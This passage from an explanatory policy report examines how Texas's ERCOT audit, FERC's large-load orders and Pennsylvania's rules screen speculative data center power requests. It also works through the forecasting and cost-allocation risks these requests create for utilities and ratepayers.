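That 59% may include sound projects that filed in the spring and didn't have time to complete a study, so it doesn't measure how much of the queue is speculative. The 47 projects without a model are more suspicious, since their developers had a study and still didn't submit a file they needed to stay in the batch. But good models were evidently hard to produce. In a presentation to the commission, ERCOT (2026) reported that it had reviewed 290 models by 20 August and found only about 18% acceptable on the first attempt.

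Qualifying doesn't prove a project is real, either. The base load and undecided projects total 90 GW, close to the 99 GW that SemiAnalysis did not class as phantom in April. The similarity may be a coincidence, because ERCOT looked at completed studies while SemiAnalysis looked at land, permits and power. Webb reported that officials considered 65 GW the most likely to be built by 2032. Even that would equal about 70% of Texas's record demand.

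### What the directive stopped

ERCOT responded to the order the same day by pausing the Batch Zero study. It also stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more the final approval they need to switch on. The pause immediately affected 17 large projects that had finished every other step and expected to open before the end of 2026. Together they planned to reach a peak demand of 6,608 MW over about five years.

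According to ERCOT's presentation, several kinds of projects could continue during the halt. Data centers from 25 MW to just under 75 MW could still connect through their local utility. ERCOT could also approve factories and other large customers that weren't data centers or cryptocurrency mines. The order may also not have applied to projects in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, or to those that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid. Some descriptions of the halt are therefore too broad. Foley & Lardner told clients that the directive covered data centers of every size, and Octus, a financial news service, reported that every project in the pipeline was on hold.

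Some engineering work also continued. ERCOT checks every quarter whether the grid will stay stable as new power plants and large customers connect, and a data center can't switch on until it has been through one of these checks. The commission let ERCOT include likely base load projects before their final classification. ERCOT expected to check six projects totaling 1,959 MW in the August round and as many as 17 totaling 6,874 MW in the November round. Without this exception, projects planning to open in the first half of 2027 could have missed their dates even if they later passed the audit.

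### What the audit asks

In the first of the audit's two parts, ERCOT checks whether projects meet the conditions for Batch Zero. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT had already planned spot checks of the eligible projects and that the directive moved this work ahead of the study.

Many of the original conditions required only an attestation, a legal declaration that the developer had done what the rules asked. For the audit, ERCOT listed documents that could support each attestation. A developer that attested to ordering equipment with a long delivery time might have to produce purchase orders and delivery schedules, and one that attested to having a tenant might have to produce a binding contract. For financial security, ERCOT may ask for the letter of credit and a bank statement, which should expose anything like the $1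 letter of credit in Illinois. ERCOT also planned to inspect the sites of some base load projects that wanted power before April 2027.

These documents are much better evidence than declarations, but the requirements depend on how a project qualified. Studied loads have fewer requirements than many base loads. A studied load could pass the audit without showing that it has a tenant or a construction contract, though it would still have to show site control and disclose similar requests. Projects that pass can therefore differ greatly in how ready they are.

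The second part is a community impact review, which also covers data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 MW or more. In April, ERCOT counted 157 projects between 25 and 75 MW, totaling 8,766 MW. In September, it planned to survey more than 400 projects altogether, according to KWBU's *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026).

The directive asks each developer about five subjects:

- **Ownership:** who owns and controls the project.
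- **Public money:** the tax breaks, grants and other state or local assistance it receives or expects.
- **Power:** its annual and peak demand, and any plans to build generation on site or otherwise reduce demand on the grid.
- **Water:** its annual and peak use, the source of the water and the method of cooling.
- **Neighbors:** its plans for noise, light, traffic, setbacks and emergencies.

Only some of these answers help show whether a data center will be built. Ownership records can help ERCOT find duplicate requests. Plans for on-site power could show that a project needs less grid power than it requested. The answers about water are less direct evidence, but a developer who can't name a water source or cooling method probably hasn't designed much of the building.

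The tax questions are more about whether Texas benefits from data centers than whether planned ones are real. The state's sales tax exemptions for data centers cost an estimated $14.6 million in the 2014–2015 budget period and could cost $3.3 billion in 2028–2029, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026). Abbott says he wants lawmakers to repeal some of these exemptions.

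Texas had already asked for some of this information without halting connections. State water officials told lawmakers in June that only 17% of data centers had answered a mandatory water-use survey, even though ignoring it can be a misdemeanor, Webb reported. A voluntary survey by the utility commission got answers from fewer than 30%. Developers had more reason to answer ERCOT's eligibility questions, because a large project that doesn't respond loses its place in Batch Zero. For projects that don't respond to the community review, ERCOT's presentation mentions only a confidential list.

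### What has happened since August

ERCOT missed its 7 August deadline for telling developers how it had classified their projects, and on 20 August the commission excused the delay. ERCOT sent out conditional classifications on 3 September. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) warned clients that a developer disputing a move from base load to studied load had only three business days for some steps.

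The September notices show why ERCOT wanted to check developers' claims. Some projects had applied as data centers already receiving power, but ERCOT provisionally decided they didn't qualify on that basis, according to its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). ERCOT planned to ask the commission to let these projects reapply on other grounds, with 14 business days to send new documents.

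ERCOT was stricter with developers who wanted to skip a requirement. It had received 41 requests for exceptions and decided not to pursue 27, including 21 from projects without a qualifying study. It was still considering 11, mostly about the deadline for posting security. Its presentation doesn't give the status of the other three.

ERCOT released the questions in its community survey on 18 September, the day the commission adopted its softened rule (Weber, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*, 2026). ERCOT scheduled October and November to ask follow-up questions and let developers explain inconsistencies.

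State environmental regulators had started reviewing data center permits again by 18 November, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026). This didn't restart grid connections, which depend on ERCOT and the utility commission. Large data centers were still waiting for the audit, which ERCOT had not released by 7 December, according to *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (Focal News, 2026).

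ERCOT plans to file both reports on 10 December, and the commission will meet on 17 December. If approvals resume that day, the halt will have lasted four and a half months. The reports should give the first counts of how many developers answered and how many projects failed. In mid-August, ERCOT expected to audit 250 to 300 projects, fewer than the 326 it had listed as eligible in July. But the August figure may be a rough estimate, so the difference doesn't show that developers withdrew because of the directive.

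The effect on planning will last longer than the audit. ERCOT's general counsel, Chad Seely, told the commission in August that ERCOT would miss the 9 April 2027 deadline for its Batch Zero study, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). The delay also holds up ERCOT's long-term demand forecast. Before the halt, ERCOT expected to open applications for the next batch in summer 2027 and publish the final transmission plan that fall, according to the American Public Power Association.

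Texas lawmakers could change the process again when they meet in January 2027, and the commission expects to ask them for more authority over data centers. Abbott may not be in office to sign a resulting bill, since Rains describes him as the outgoing governor. His Democratic opponent in the November election, Gina Hinojosa, had called the directive inadequate and wanted a moratorium until the legislature met.

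### Should the finished projects have had to wait?

The best argument for the directive is that ERCOT should check projects before it studies them. A project that doesn't qualify for Batch Zero can take capacity from one that does and lead ERCOT to plan a line that nobody needs. If ERCOT discovered the mistake after the study, it might have to repeat much of the analysis. Checking first delays the study by a few months but gives ERCOT a better list of projects to study. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the utility commission, said the aim was to give people more confidence in Batch Zero.

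This argument is a much stronger reason to delay the study than to hold up the 17 projects that needed only permission to switch on. They had passed ERCOT's other checks, and a nearly finished data center is easy to verify because an inspector can visit it. ERCOT could have inspected these sites first and let each one open as it passed. Some weren't due to open until late in the year, so their delay may be shorter than the halt.

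Abbott also had reason to include them because the state loses much of its leverage over a data center once the site has power, and the water surveys had shown how few companies answer without that pressure. If the state needed the information to protect local water supplies, getting it before the data centers opened made sense. But the state could have demanded answers from the 17 developers within a few weeks, without making them wait for hundreds of other companies to answer.

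*Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by BloombergNEF, an energy research company, that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center demand and cost projects up to $15 billion. That maximum is about $300,000 per megawatt, or $90 million for a 300 MW data center, which is roughly 2.5% of its construction cost at the $12 million per megawatt that industry sources gave Reuters. But 49.8 GW is more than seven times the planned peak demand of the projects waiting to switch on, so most of the delayed demand must come from projects with more work to do. Some of these would probably have opened late anyway.

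The industry's public response was mild. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Webb that the audit could distinguish responsible developers from bad actors, but asked the state to move quickly. Some opponents of data centers thought the order did too little. Adrian Shelley, Texas director of the consumer group Public Citizen, called it "another Band-Aid." Abbott also had a political motive, because a Fox News poll released the week before had put him only one percentage point ahead of Hinojosa. That motive may explain why the order combined questions about grid planning, noise and tax breaks, though it doesn't make the checks less useful.

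The delay is hardest on small developers. Arushi Sharma Frank, an investor, told Webb that the larger projects in Batch Zero already had good financing and could probably wait. Landon Lill, an energy lawyer at Baker Botts, said that smaller developers couldn't afford to keep their financing in place for so long. One of his clients had already asked whether it could leave Batch Zero and recover its $50,000 per megawatt. A hyperscaler holding several sites as hedges can afford to wait at all of them. If small developers withdraw during the audit, the queue will get shorter, but it may lose some projects that had land, a tenant and a workable plan when the halt began.

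## What do federal regulators and other states require?

Texas has unusual freedom to set rules for data centers because the ERCOT grid lies within the state and is mostly outside federal control. In most of the country, connecting a large data center to the grid depends on decisions by both state regulators and FERC.

Under the Federal Power Act, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which one company sells electricity to another for resale. States regulate retail sales to the customer that uses the electricity, as well as power plants and local distribution lines. For a 300 MW data center, the division works roughly like this:

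| Decision | Who regulates it |
|---|---|
| Which company may sell electricity to the data center | State |
| The data center's retail rates and minimum bill | State |
| Where the data center may stand | State and local governments |
| How the grid operator or utility studies the effect on the transmission system | FERC |
| What utilities pay to use the transmission system | FERC |
| How a utility divides that cost among households and businesses | State |

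States clearly have jurisdiction over connecting a small data center to a neighborhood power line. Jurisdiction is less clear for a 300 MW data center, because it connects directly to high-voltage lines that FERC regulates but buys its electricity at retail, which states regulate.

FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, claims federal authority over the study of a new data center. The study determines which transmission upgrades are needed, and their cost goes into transmission rates, which FERC has to keep just and reasonable. FERC left open how far its authority extends over other parts of connecting a data center. Most of its proposed rules would also apply to the utility that buys transmission service on the data center's behalf. They would apply to the data center directly only where state law or a utility's own offer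 lets it buy that service itself.

### From a national rule to six orders

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to standardize the procedures and contracts for connecting large loads. The proposal covered new loads above 20 MW that connect directly to interstate transmission lines, according to Compute Law Blog. PJM (2025) told its members that Wright wanted final action by 30 April 2026.

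FERC instead ordered six grid operators on 18 June 2026 to justify their existing rules or propose new ones within 60 days. The six are PJM and the operators in New England, New York, California, the Midwest (MISO) and the central states (the Southwest Power Pool, or SPP). Axios' *Energy regulators push for faster AI data center grid connections* explained that FERC wanted to act quickly and avoid lawsuits over state authority. The six regions have more than 200 million people in 30 states but exclude most of Texas, the Southeast and much of the West.

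The orders didn't themselves change any tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). But FERC Commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

### What FERC asked for

The PJM order suggests applying the new rules to customers of at least 50 MW that connect above 69 kilovolts and don't share a connection with a power plant. FERC's findings are preliminary, and PJM could propose other terms if it can defend them.

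#### Speed

FERC thought studies should take no more than 60 to 90 days and end with an estimate of the cost and construction time. Studies in grid operators' regions typically take 6 to 24 months, according to the ESIG presentation. SPP had already adopted a 90-day process, which FERC approved in January 2026.

Faster studies don't shorten construction, so FERC also wanted engineers to consider equipment that gets more capacity out of existing lines. This equipment can take one to three years to install. If engineers chose a conventional upgrade instead, they would have to explain why. FERC also asked PJM to consider interruptible service for data centers willing to cut their power use while they wait for upgrades.

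#### Payment for upgrades

FERC's main financial proposal is a cost recovery agreement. The utility serving the data center would guarantee a minimum payment toward the transmission system, backed by collateral, even if the data center used less power than planned or never opened. FERC had already accepted similar agreements from Exelon, but in those, Exelon's customers guarantee the payment themselves.

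The difference matters because state and federal rules protect different people. Suppose two utilities split the cost of a transmission system equally. One of them, the host, has a data center customer that needs upgrades costing $10 million a year but never opens. If each guarantee covers the full cost within its reach, the bill falls as follows:

| Protection in place | Developer pays | Host utility's other customers pay | Neighboring utility's customers pay |
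|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| State tariff only | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| Federal agreement only | $0 | $10 million | $0 |
| Both | $10 million | $0 | $0 |

A federal agreement alone could leave the host utility's households worse off than no agreement, because the utility needs a state-approved contract to collect the money from the developer. FERC would let the utility count collateral that the data center has already posted under a retail contract, so the developer wouldn't have to post it twice.

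The size of the guarantee would depend on how many megawatts the utility requested for the data center, but FERC didn't set a percentage. If a grid operator required a guarantee for the full request, a 200 MW data center would need one covering 200 MW, compared with 128 MW under the terms of ComEd's agreement with Aligned.

Even together, the two protections may not cover the cost of large regional lines. The Kansas utility commission told FERC that its state tariff can't protect Kansans from the cost of a regional line planned for data centers that never appear. PJM has a similar problem because it spreads half the cost of its biggest reliability lines across the whole region according to each area's demand. Buckeye Power, which supplies Ohio's electric cooperatives, said about 10 GW of growth around Dominion's territory had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.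 FERC said it didn't intend to change how regions share these costs.

#### Proof of readiness

FERC asked PJM to consider a non-refundable application fee, followed by milestones or financial commitments that become more demanding at each stage of the study. An applicant would also have to disclose any substantially similar request pending for the same data center customer.

FERC pointed to SPP as an example. SPP charges a nonrefundable $10,000 application fee and takes a $100,000 study deposit, plus another $200,000 if the project needs a more detailed electrical study. FERC found that the deposits would discourage speculative requests. But even the full $310,000 is less than a tenth of the $4 million that a one-in-five place was worth in the earlier example, so most of the deterrence would have to come from the later commitments.

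### How the grid operators responded

PJM filed a plan on 13 August for dealing with data centers that arrive before there are enough power plants. Customers that didn't bring their own supply would receive an interim service. In a severe shortage, utilities would have to reduce those customers' demand before cutting off households, according to the American Public Power Association.

FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found PJM's method of cutting large loads intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory. FERC also denied a complaint from PJM's market monitor asking that PJM be allowed to turn away large loads, according to RTO Insider. Neither decision prevents a grid operator from asking for proof that a project is real, but they show that FERC's authority over transmission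 studies doesn't let a grid operator treat retail customers however it chooses.

The June orders allowed grid operators to ask for up to 90 days beyond the original August deadline, and their main proposals arrived about 90 days after it. All six filed between 13 and 19 November, according to Gayed (2026) in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*.

PJM proposed studying large loads and power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own power supply, and clearer cost reporting (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That is at least four times as long as FERC suggested for a large-load study. PJM may be able to justify the extra time because a joint review could find cheaper upgrades when a data center and a power plant are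 close together. FERC also wanted operators to examine this.

New England's proposal is closer to FERC's example. Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026) describes a 50 MW threshold, a $50,000 application fee and a $150,000 study deposit, starting on 1 June 2027. Customers with interruptible service might have to cut their demand when the wholesale price exceeds $250 per megawatt-hour (the energy one megawatt delivers in an hour).

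FERC still has to decide whether to accept the November proposals. Until it does, developers in these regions mostly face the rules of individual utilities and states.

### What Pennsylvania requires

Pennsylvania's utility commission proposed a nonbinding model tariff for large customers on a 3–2 vote in November 2025 (Pennsylvania PUC's *PUC Advances Plan to Balance Data Center Growth and Consumer Protection* (2025)) and adopted a modified version 5–0 in April 2026 (Pennsylvania PUC's *PUC Acts to Protect Ratepayers, Guide Data Center Growth* (2026)).

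Pennsylvania's model tariff covers a single customer with a contract above 50 MW, or several customers close together whose contracts total at least 100 MW, according to K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff for Large Load Customers* (2026). A 120 MW campus split into three 40 MW customers would still be covered, but a 90 MW campus split in two might not be.

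The model's most unusual recommendation is about who pays for upgrades. The commission advised utilities to charge a large customer for any upgrade that they wouldn't have needed "but for" its connection, even if other customers also benefit, Utility Dive reported. Most utilities instead treat upgrades to the wider network as a shared benefit. If a data center needs a $50 million substation that also makes a nearby town's supply more reliable, the data center would pay the full $50 million under Pennsylvania's approach. That may be more than its fair share, but it gives a developer a strong reason not to request power it doesn't need. The commission also advised utilities to let large customers build some of the upgrades themselves.

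Zimmerman (2026), in *Pennsylvania regulators move to protect utility customers from data center costs*, praised the cost rule on behalf of the Environmental Defense Fund but said that the commission still had to put it into practice and fill many gaps. The chair of Iowa's utility regulator described one obstacle at a federal-state meeting in February, saying that states can't charge the right customer for an upgrade if they can't see what caused it. FERC's June order would help by requiring PJM to publish the local upgrades that utilities plan for large loads, and their cost.

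#### Twenty permit applications for more than 100 projects

Governor Josh Shapiro added separate requirements on 18 August 2026, two weeks after Abbott ordered the Texas audit. His executive order calls for stricter permitting of data centers of 25 MW or more and fuller disclosure of their plans and end users, according to the Reuters review carried by Allwork.Space. A 40 MW data center would therefore fall under the order but would not, on its own, fall under the model tariff.

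The governor's office had found permit applications for only 20 of the state's more than 100 proposed data centers, but the rest aren't necessarily fake. A developer that can't get power until 2031 has little reason to finish its permit applications in 2026. The count also ignores the size of each project, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the requested power is doubtful. Most of the proposals lack a customer, which is a worse sign than missing permits because a developer usually needs a customer's payments to borrow money for construction. The disclosure requirement should make it easier to see which proposals have no customer.

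Many other states regulate data centers for reasons other than testing whether planned projects are real. *Data Center Energy Impacts and State Responses* (Fitzpatrick, 2025) identifies nine types of state law, from measures that encourage new power plants to energy conditions on tax breaks. In Illinois, for example, a data center that wants certain tax exemptions must certify that it is carbon neutral or meets a green building standard within two years of starting operation. This requirement may reduce pollution, but it can't help a utility identify a project that will never open.

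### Do different rules push requests across state lines?

Some requests can move to another state more easily than others. A strict Ohio rule will probably end a request from a landowner who wants to sell a powered site there, because the land can't be moved to Indiana. A company comparing several sites can drop the one in Ohio and keep the rest.

If a strict rule leads the company with five equally promising sites to drop one, its remaining places in line become more valuable. Each of the other four sites has a one-in-four chance, so the value of each place rises from $4 million to $5 million if nothing else changes. The company has more reason to hold those places and may look for a new site in a state with cheaper terms.

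It is harder to show that projects have moved between states on a large scale. AEP Ohio's tariff removed about 17 GW of requests from its queue, and Texas's queue then grew by 248 GW between late 2025 and August 2026. Even if every lost Ohio request had moved to Texas, those requests would explain only about 7% of the growth. Nobody publishes a list that tracks projects between states, so the true share could be much smaller.

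Developers care about more than fees. In July 2025, Maria Faconti, an energy lawyer at K&L Gates, said that interest in Texas hadn't stalled while lawmakers debated Senate Bill 6, and that developers worried most about delays (Plautz 2025, *Rulemakers play catch-up as data centers multiply*). A state with expensive requirements but quick connections might keep more projects than a cheaper state with a seven-year wait.

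In its comments on Wright's request, PJM (2025) argued for a level playing field across the country. FERC's orders could narrow the differences among the six regions, although it deliberately left room for each to write its own rules. CEBA, a group of companies that buy clean energy, told FERC that developers file multiple requests to find out what each site would cost and when it could get power. If studies were finished within 90 days, developers could drop bad sites sooner, but they would also have more reason to ask about additional ones.

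### Could a shared register catch duplicates?

A register could identify duplicate requests if it recorded the parent company, the intended user, the size of the project and the date it needs power. The number it found would depend mostly on how much of the country it covered.

Suppose a company requests 300 MW at each of five sites, two in PJM and one each in SPP, Georgia and Texas, but intends to build only one data center. Planners would count 1,500 MW if nobody compared the requests. Catching every duplicate within PJM would reduce the total to 1,200 MW, and a register shared by FERC's six grid operators would reduce it to 900 MW. The total would fall to the actual 300 MW only if the register also included Georgia and Texas.

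PJM has started to address duplicate requests within its own region, telling FERC in January that it was improving how its forecasts handle them (PJM, 2026). In June, PJM's *CIFP Connect & Manage* (2026) proposed a register of large loads, mainly to help states decide whose demand to reduce in an emergency. PJM included the register in its August filing to support the interim service, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. FERC rejected that service in October, so the register may need a new purpose.

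A register would be useful for finding duplicate requests. FERC's proposed disclosure rule relies on developers to report their own similar requests, and grid operators could use a register to check those reports. They could compare company names in confidence and publish only the corrected totals, which would address developers' worry about revealing their plans to competitors.

The register would still miss some duplicates. For example, two developers may each plan a 300 MW data center for the same prospective tenant, which neither can name because it hasn't signed a contract. The register would be most useful for finding requests that one parent company files through several subsidiaries. Texas used to let developers name only an affiliate, but it now asks for the ultimate owner in its audit, and Pennsylvania asks for the end user. If the two states compared the developers' answers, they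 could look for matches that PJM and ERCOT can't find separately.

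## How much should planners build for, and who pays if they are wrong?

Even a list of requests without duplicates isn't a forecast. Some of the projects on it will never open, and others will open late or use less power than they requested. To estimate how much demand a project will add by a given year, a planner needs roughly this calculation:

*expected demand = power requested × chance that the project is open by then × share of the request it will use by then*

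If a 300 MW project has a 50% chance of opening by 2030 and would use 70% of its requested power that year, it adds 105 MW to the forecast. Both percentages are hard to estimate because AI data centers are too new to have a long record. *Building Resilient Foundations for Large Loads* (Eberle and Kadoch, 2026) cites forecasts of US data center demand in 2030 that range from about 200 to 400 terawatt-hours. The difference is equivalent to about 23 GW running around the clock, or nearly as much electricity as California's power plants generated in 2023.

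### How AEP turned 35 GW into 6.7 GW

In September 2024, AEP asked PJM to add 8,122 MW to its 2029 demand forecast for AEP's territory and 17,890 MW to its 2030 forecast. Most of the new demand was from data centers.

For the years through 2029, AEP counted only customers that had signed a letter of agreement, which commits them to pay for engineering and connection costs. Customers also had to have signed, or be negotiating, an electric service agreement, which usually obliges them to buy a minimum amount of energy for several years. Customers representing more than 7 GW of the 8.1 GW had signed both.

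AEP couldn't use the same test for later years. In parts of Ohio and Indiana, the grid had no capacity for new customers, so AEP wouldn't sign contracts with them. But without contracts, it couldn't justify the lines that would add capacity. AEP called this a "circular reference" and avoided it by counting some customers that hadn't signed.

AEP Ohio had requests for about 35 GW. AEP kept only the customers that controlled their land and were ready to sign, then multiplied their demand by 60%, the minimum share that Ohio customers had to pay for at the time. The result was 6.7 GW. Working backward, the customers that passed the first two tests must have wanted about 11.2 GW:

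*11.2 GW × 60% = 6.7 GW*

The land and readiness tests therefore removed about 24 GW, and the multiplication removed another 4.5 GW. AEP assigned all of the remaining demand to 2030, but PJM's staff asked AEP to spread it over three years to better match how quickly new lines could open.

The 60% is the share of its request that a customer pays for even if it uses nothing. If AEP builds only for that share, and its charges reflect its costs, minimum bills should cover the new equipment for as long as the contracts last. The 60% is not an estimate of the chance that a data center will open or of how much of its request it will use. AEP's records show that data centers use more than 80% of their peak demand on average, and large hyperscale ones as much as 95%.

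This approach protects other customers from overbuilding, but it could leave the grid short of capacity. If all 11.2 GW opened and used 85% of the requested power, demand would reach 9.5 GW, or 2.8 GW more than AEP had planned for. The method also produces a higher forecast when the minimum bill rises, even though stricter terms make customers less likely to sign. AEP Ohio's 2025 tariff raised the minimum to 85%, which would have increased the forecast for the same customers from 6.7 GW to 9.5 GW.

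By February 2026, developers had signed for 5.6 GW under the new tariff, about half of the 11.2 GW. The line they need will probably not open until late 2031. So AEP's forecast was too early and may have been somewhat too high, but it was much closer than the 35 GW in the queue.

AEP had also argued that its growing queue offered protection, presumably because another customer could replace one that dropped out. That was less reassuring after AEP Ohio began asking for commitments and its queue shrank by more than half twice within seven months.

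### Discounts for contract stage and past use

Dominion's three contracts allow a more gradual discount, because a planner can give each stage its own chance of success. Suppose customers have requested 1,000 MW at each stage, and the chances are 30%, 60% and 90%. The forecast would be:

*(1,000 × 30%) + (1,000 × 60%) + (1,000 × 90%) = 1,800 MW*

Counting a percentage of each project's requested power, depending on its stage, is better than counting every project in full or not at all, because the forecast changes as customers commit more money. A utility can base the percentages on how many past customers dropped out at each stage, but most of those customers requested far less power than a new AI campus needs, so their record may be a poor guide.

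Planners can also compare what data centers requested with what they use. In March 2026, large customers in ERCOT's region were using 43% of the power ERCOT had approved for them. Applying that share to a 300 MW request would give a forecast of 129 MW. That forecast is reasonable while a data center is still filling up, but probably too low for later years. A planner who uses the 43% and also moves every opening date back would count some of the same delay twice.

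For Texas, deciding which projects to count matters even more than the discount. ERCOT's July sorting of its queue gives a rough range for 2032, the last year that its Batch Zero study covers:

| Projects counted | Full request | 43% of request |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 65 GW | 28 GW |
| All projects eligible for Batch Zero | 204 GW | 88 GW |

ERCOT's record demand is 91 GW. The lowest number in the table is less than a third of that, and the highest is more than double. Neither is a likely forecast, because the highest assumes that every eligible developer builds on time and uses its full request, and the lowest assumes that data centers will still be mostly unfilled in 2032.

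A single forecast can mislead when demand is this uncertain. Eberle and Kadoch recommend testing plans against several scenarios and modeling data centers that can cut their demand at busy times. A substation that is useful in every scenario is a safer investment than one needed only if 204 GW arrives.

### If too little demand arrives

Suppose a utility spends $500 million on lines and substations for 1 GW of new data centers, but only 400 MW arrives. If the upgrade is depreciated over 40 years and earns a 7% return, its first full year costs $12.5 million in depreciation and $35 million in return, a total of $47.5 million before taxes and upkeep.

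Suppose also that the utility charges data centers $47,500 a year per megawatt, just enough to cover the cost if all 1,000 MW arrives, and that any shortfall is split among 500,000 households:

| Case | Data centers pay | Households pay | Per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 MW arrives | $47.5 million | $0 | $0 |
| 400 MW arrives, no minimum bill | $19 million | $28.5 million | $57 |
| 400 MW arrives, 80% minimum on 1,000 MW of contracts | $38 million | $9.5 million | $19 |
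| 400 MW arrives, 80% minimum, but nobody signed for the other 600 MW | $19 million | $28.5 million | $57 |

In the last case, the minimum bill doesn't help at all, because the utility built for a forecast and can't bill developers that never signed a contract. Counting unsigned customers, as AEP did for the 2030s, creates this risk. It is safer to start planning a line based on such a forecast but wait for contracts before ordering most of the equipment.

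If the data centers left after 12 years, the utility would have $350 million of the upgrade's cost left to recover, even with contracts for all 1,000 MW. Households would owe about $37 million in the following year alone unless other customers took over the capacity.

However, other customers can sometimes use the spare capacity later. If other data centers took up the unused 600 MW at the start of the fifth year, households without the protection of a minimum bill would pay about $111 million over the first four years and nothing after that. This is more likely on a regional line in a fast-growing area than at a substation next to an undeveloped site.

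Dominion's new tariff for customers with at least 25 MW of demand sets separate minimum charges for wires and power plants. In the Belfer Center's example, a 100 MW data center that uses 30 MW in its first year would pay for 85 MW of transmission and distribution capacity, but only 60 MW of generation. The lower minimum for generation makes sense because it is easier to sell a power plant's output to someone else than to find another use for a substation. Data center operators had wanted minimums of 75% and 50% instead of 85% and 60%. Virginia's regulators approved the tariff in November 2025, and it takes effect in early 2027.

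### If too much demand arrives

If the same utility builds for only 400 MW and all 1,000 MW turns out to be real, it can put off connecting the other 600 MW, which delays data center companies and loses the region some investment. Or it can connect the full 1,000 MW and risk overloading the grid when demand is high.

Underbuilding is hard to fix quickly because transmission lines and power plants take much longer to build than data centers. The Belfer Center cites PJM projections of its reserve margin, the spare generating capacity above expected peak demand. The margin was 23% in 2023 and could fall to 5% by 2030 if developers finish few of their planned power plants, or to 15% if they finish more. A lower margin makes blackouts more likely during heat waves and plant failures.

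A utility can sometimes limit both risks by building in stages. Suppose it could build the first 400 MW of capacity for $250 million and add the rest later for $300 million. If all the demand came, building in stages would cost $50 million more than doing everything at once for $500 million. If the other 600 MW never came, the utility would save $250 million. Leaving aside the cost of any delay, it should build everything at once only if:

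*chance that the rest arrives × $50 million > chance that it doesn't × $250 million*

That is true only when the chance is above five in six (about 83%). Few projects without a signed contract could meet that standard. But delay can be very expensive for a data center company, so a developer that wants the whole upgrade immediately could offer to pay for the extra risk.

### How a forecast can raise prices before anything is built

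Building too much costs customers money only after construction starts. In PJM, a high forecast can cost them money sooner.

PJM runs auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. It forecasts that year's peak demand, adds a reserve and buys roughly that much capacity. It accepts the cheapest offers first, and every plant in the same area generally gets the price of the most expensive offer accepted. A higher forecast can therefore raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys, not just the additional part.

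Suppose PJM needs 100 GW of capacity and the price is $100 per megawatt per day. It then adds 3 GW of expected data centers to its forecast and has to accept offers of up to $150, which raises the price of all the capacity to $150. The yearly cost rises from $3.65 billion to $5.64 billion. If the data centers open, they pay about $164 million for their own 3 GW, and other customers pay more than $1.8 billion extra because their 100 GW now costs 50% more. If the data centers don't open, other customers also have to pay for the 3 GW, unless PJM can sell it back in a later auction.

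PJM's actual increase was much larger. The total cost of its capacity auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion for the year beginning in mid-2025, according to the Belfer Center. Prices also rise when power plants close, so data centers may not be the only cause.

PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that growth in existing and forecast data center demand raised capacity costs by $29.4 billion over roughly four auctions, according to the Reuters review carried by Allwork.Space. Reuters didn't report how much of that came from existing data centers and how much from forecasts. Screening requests can reduce only the part that comes from forecasts, and only where those forecasts are too high, so it would be wrong to call the whole $29.4 billion the cost of phantom demand.

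PJM's auction for 2027–2028 was the first to buy less capacity than its reliability target, according to Maize's *Ebbs and flows amid the AI deluge*. PJM's market monitor considered data center growth the main reason for the tight market. If some of the forecast demand never appears, the shortage will be smaller than the auction suggested, but customers will already have faced the higher price. PJM spokesman Jeff Shields told Reuters that the demand is real and that new power plants aren't keeping up with it.

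Making data centers pay their own way, as many politicians want, wouldn't solve this problem. A data center can pay for every unit of electricity it uses and still drive up the price for everyone else, as the economist Severin Borenstein explains in *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (Energy Institute Blog, 2026). In the example above, the data centers pay their full $164 million, and other customers still lose more than ten times as much.

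Borenstein also questions whether data centers should have to compensate other customers for higher prices. Nobody seriously asks natural gas exporters to reimburse Americans whose gas becomes more expensive. Growing demand often raises prices, which transfers money from buyers to sellers but can also encourage companies to build more power plants.

This argument is good when the new demand is real, but much weaker when the forecast includes data centers that never open. Customers then still pay power plant owners more, and the extra money may encourage investment in plants that nobody needs. PJM therefore has a strong reason to check forecasts before an auction.

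ERCOT has no comparable capacity auction, so an inflated forecast doesn't raise prices there in the same way. The bigger danger in Texas is that ERCOT will plan too many transmission lines.

### When does a large new customer raise other people's rates?

Most of the cost of the existing grid stays the same however much electricity people use, so a large new customer can lower other customers' rates by taking over part of that cost. According to ESIG's primer *Impacts of Large Loads on Electricity Rates*, written by the Brattle Group, other customers' rates tend to fall if the new customer pays more than it costs to serve, and tend to rise if it pays less.

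In a later study, Brattle and ESIG modeled how one very large new customer would affect other customers' rates under dozens of scenarios in four US power markets. Those rates fell by about 6% in the best case and rose by about 9% in the worst, according to Roberts (2026), in *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*. On a $150 monthly bill, that ranges from about $9 less to about $13.50 more.

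Three conditions explain most of the difference:

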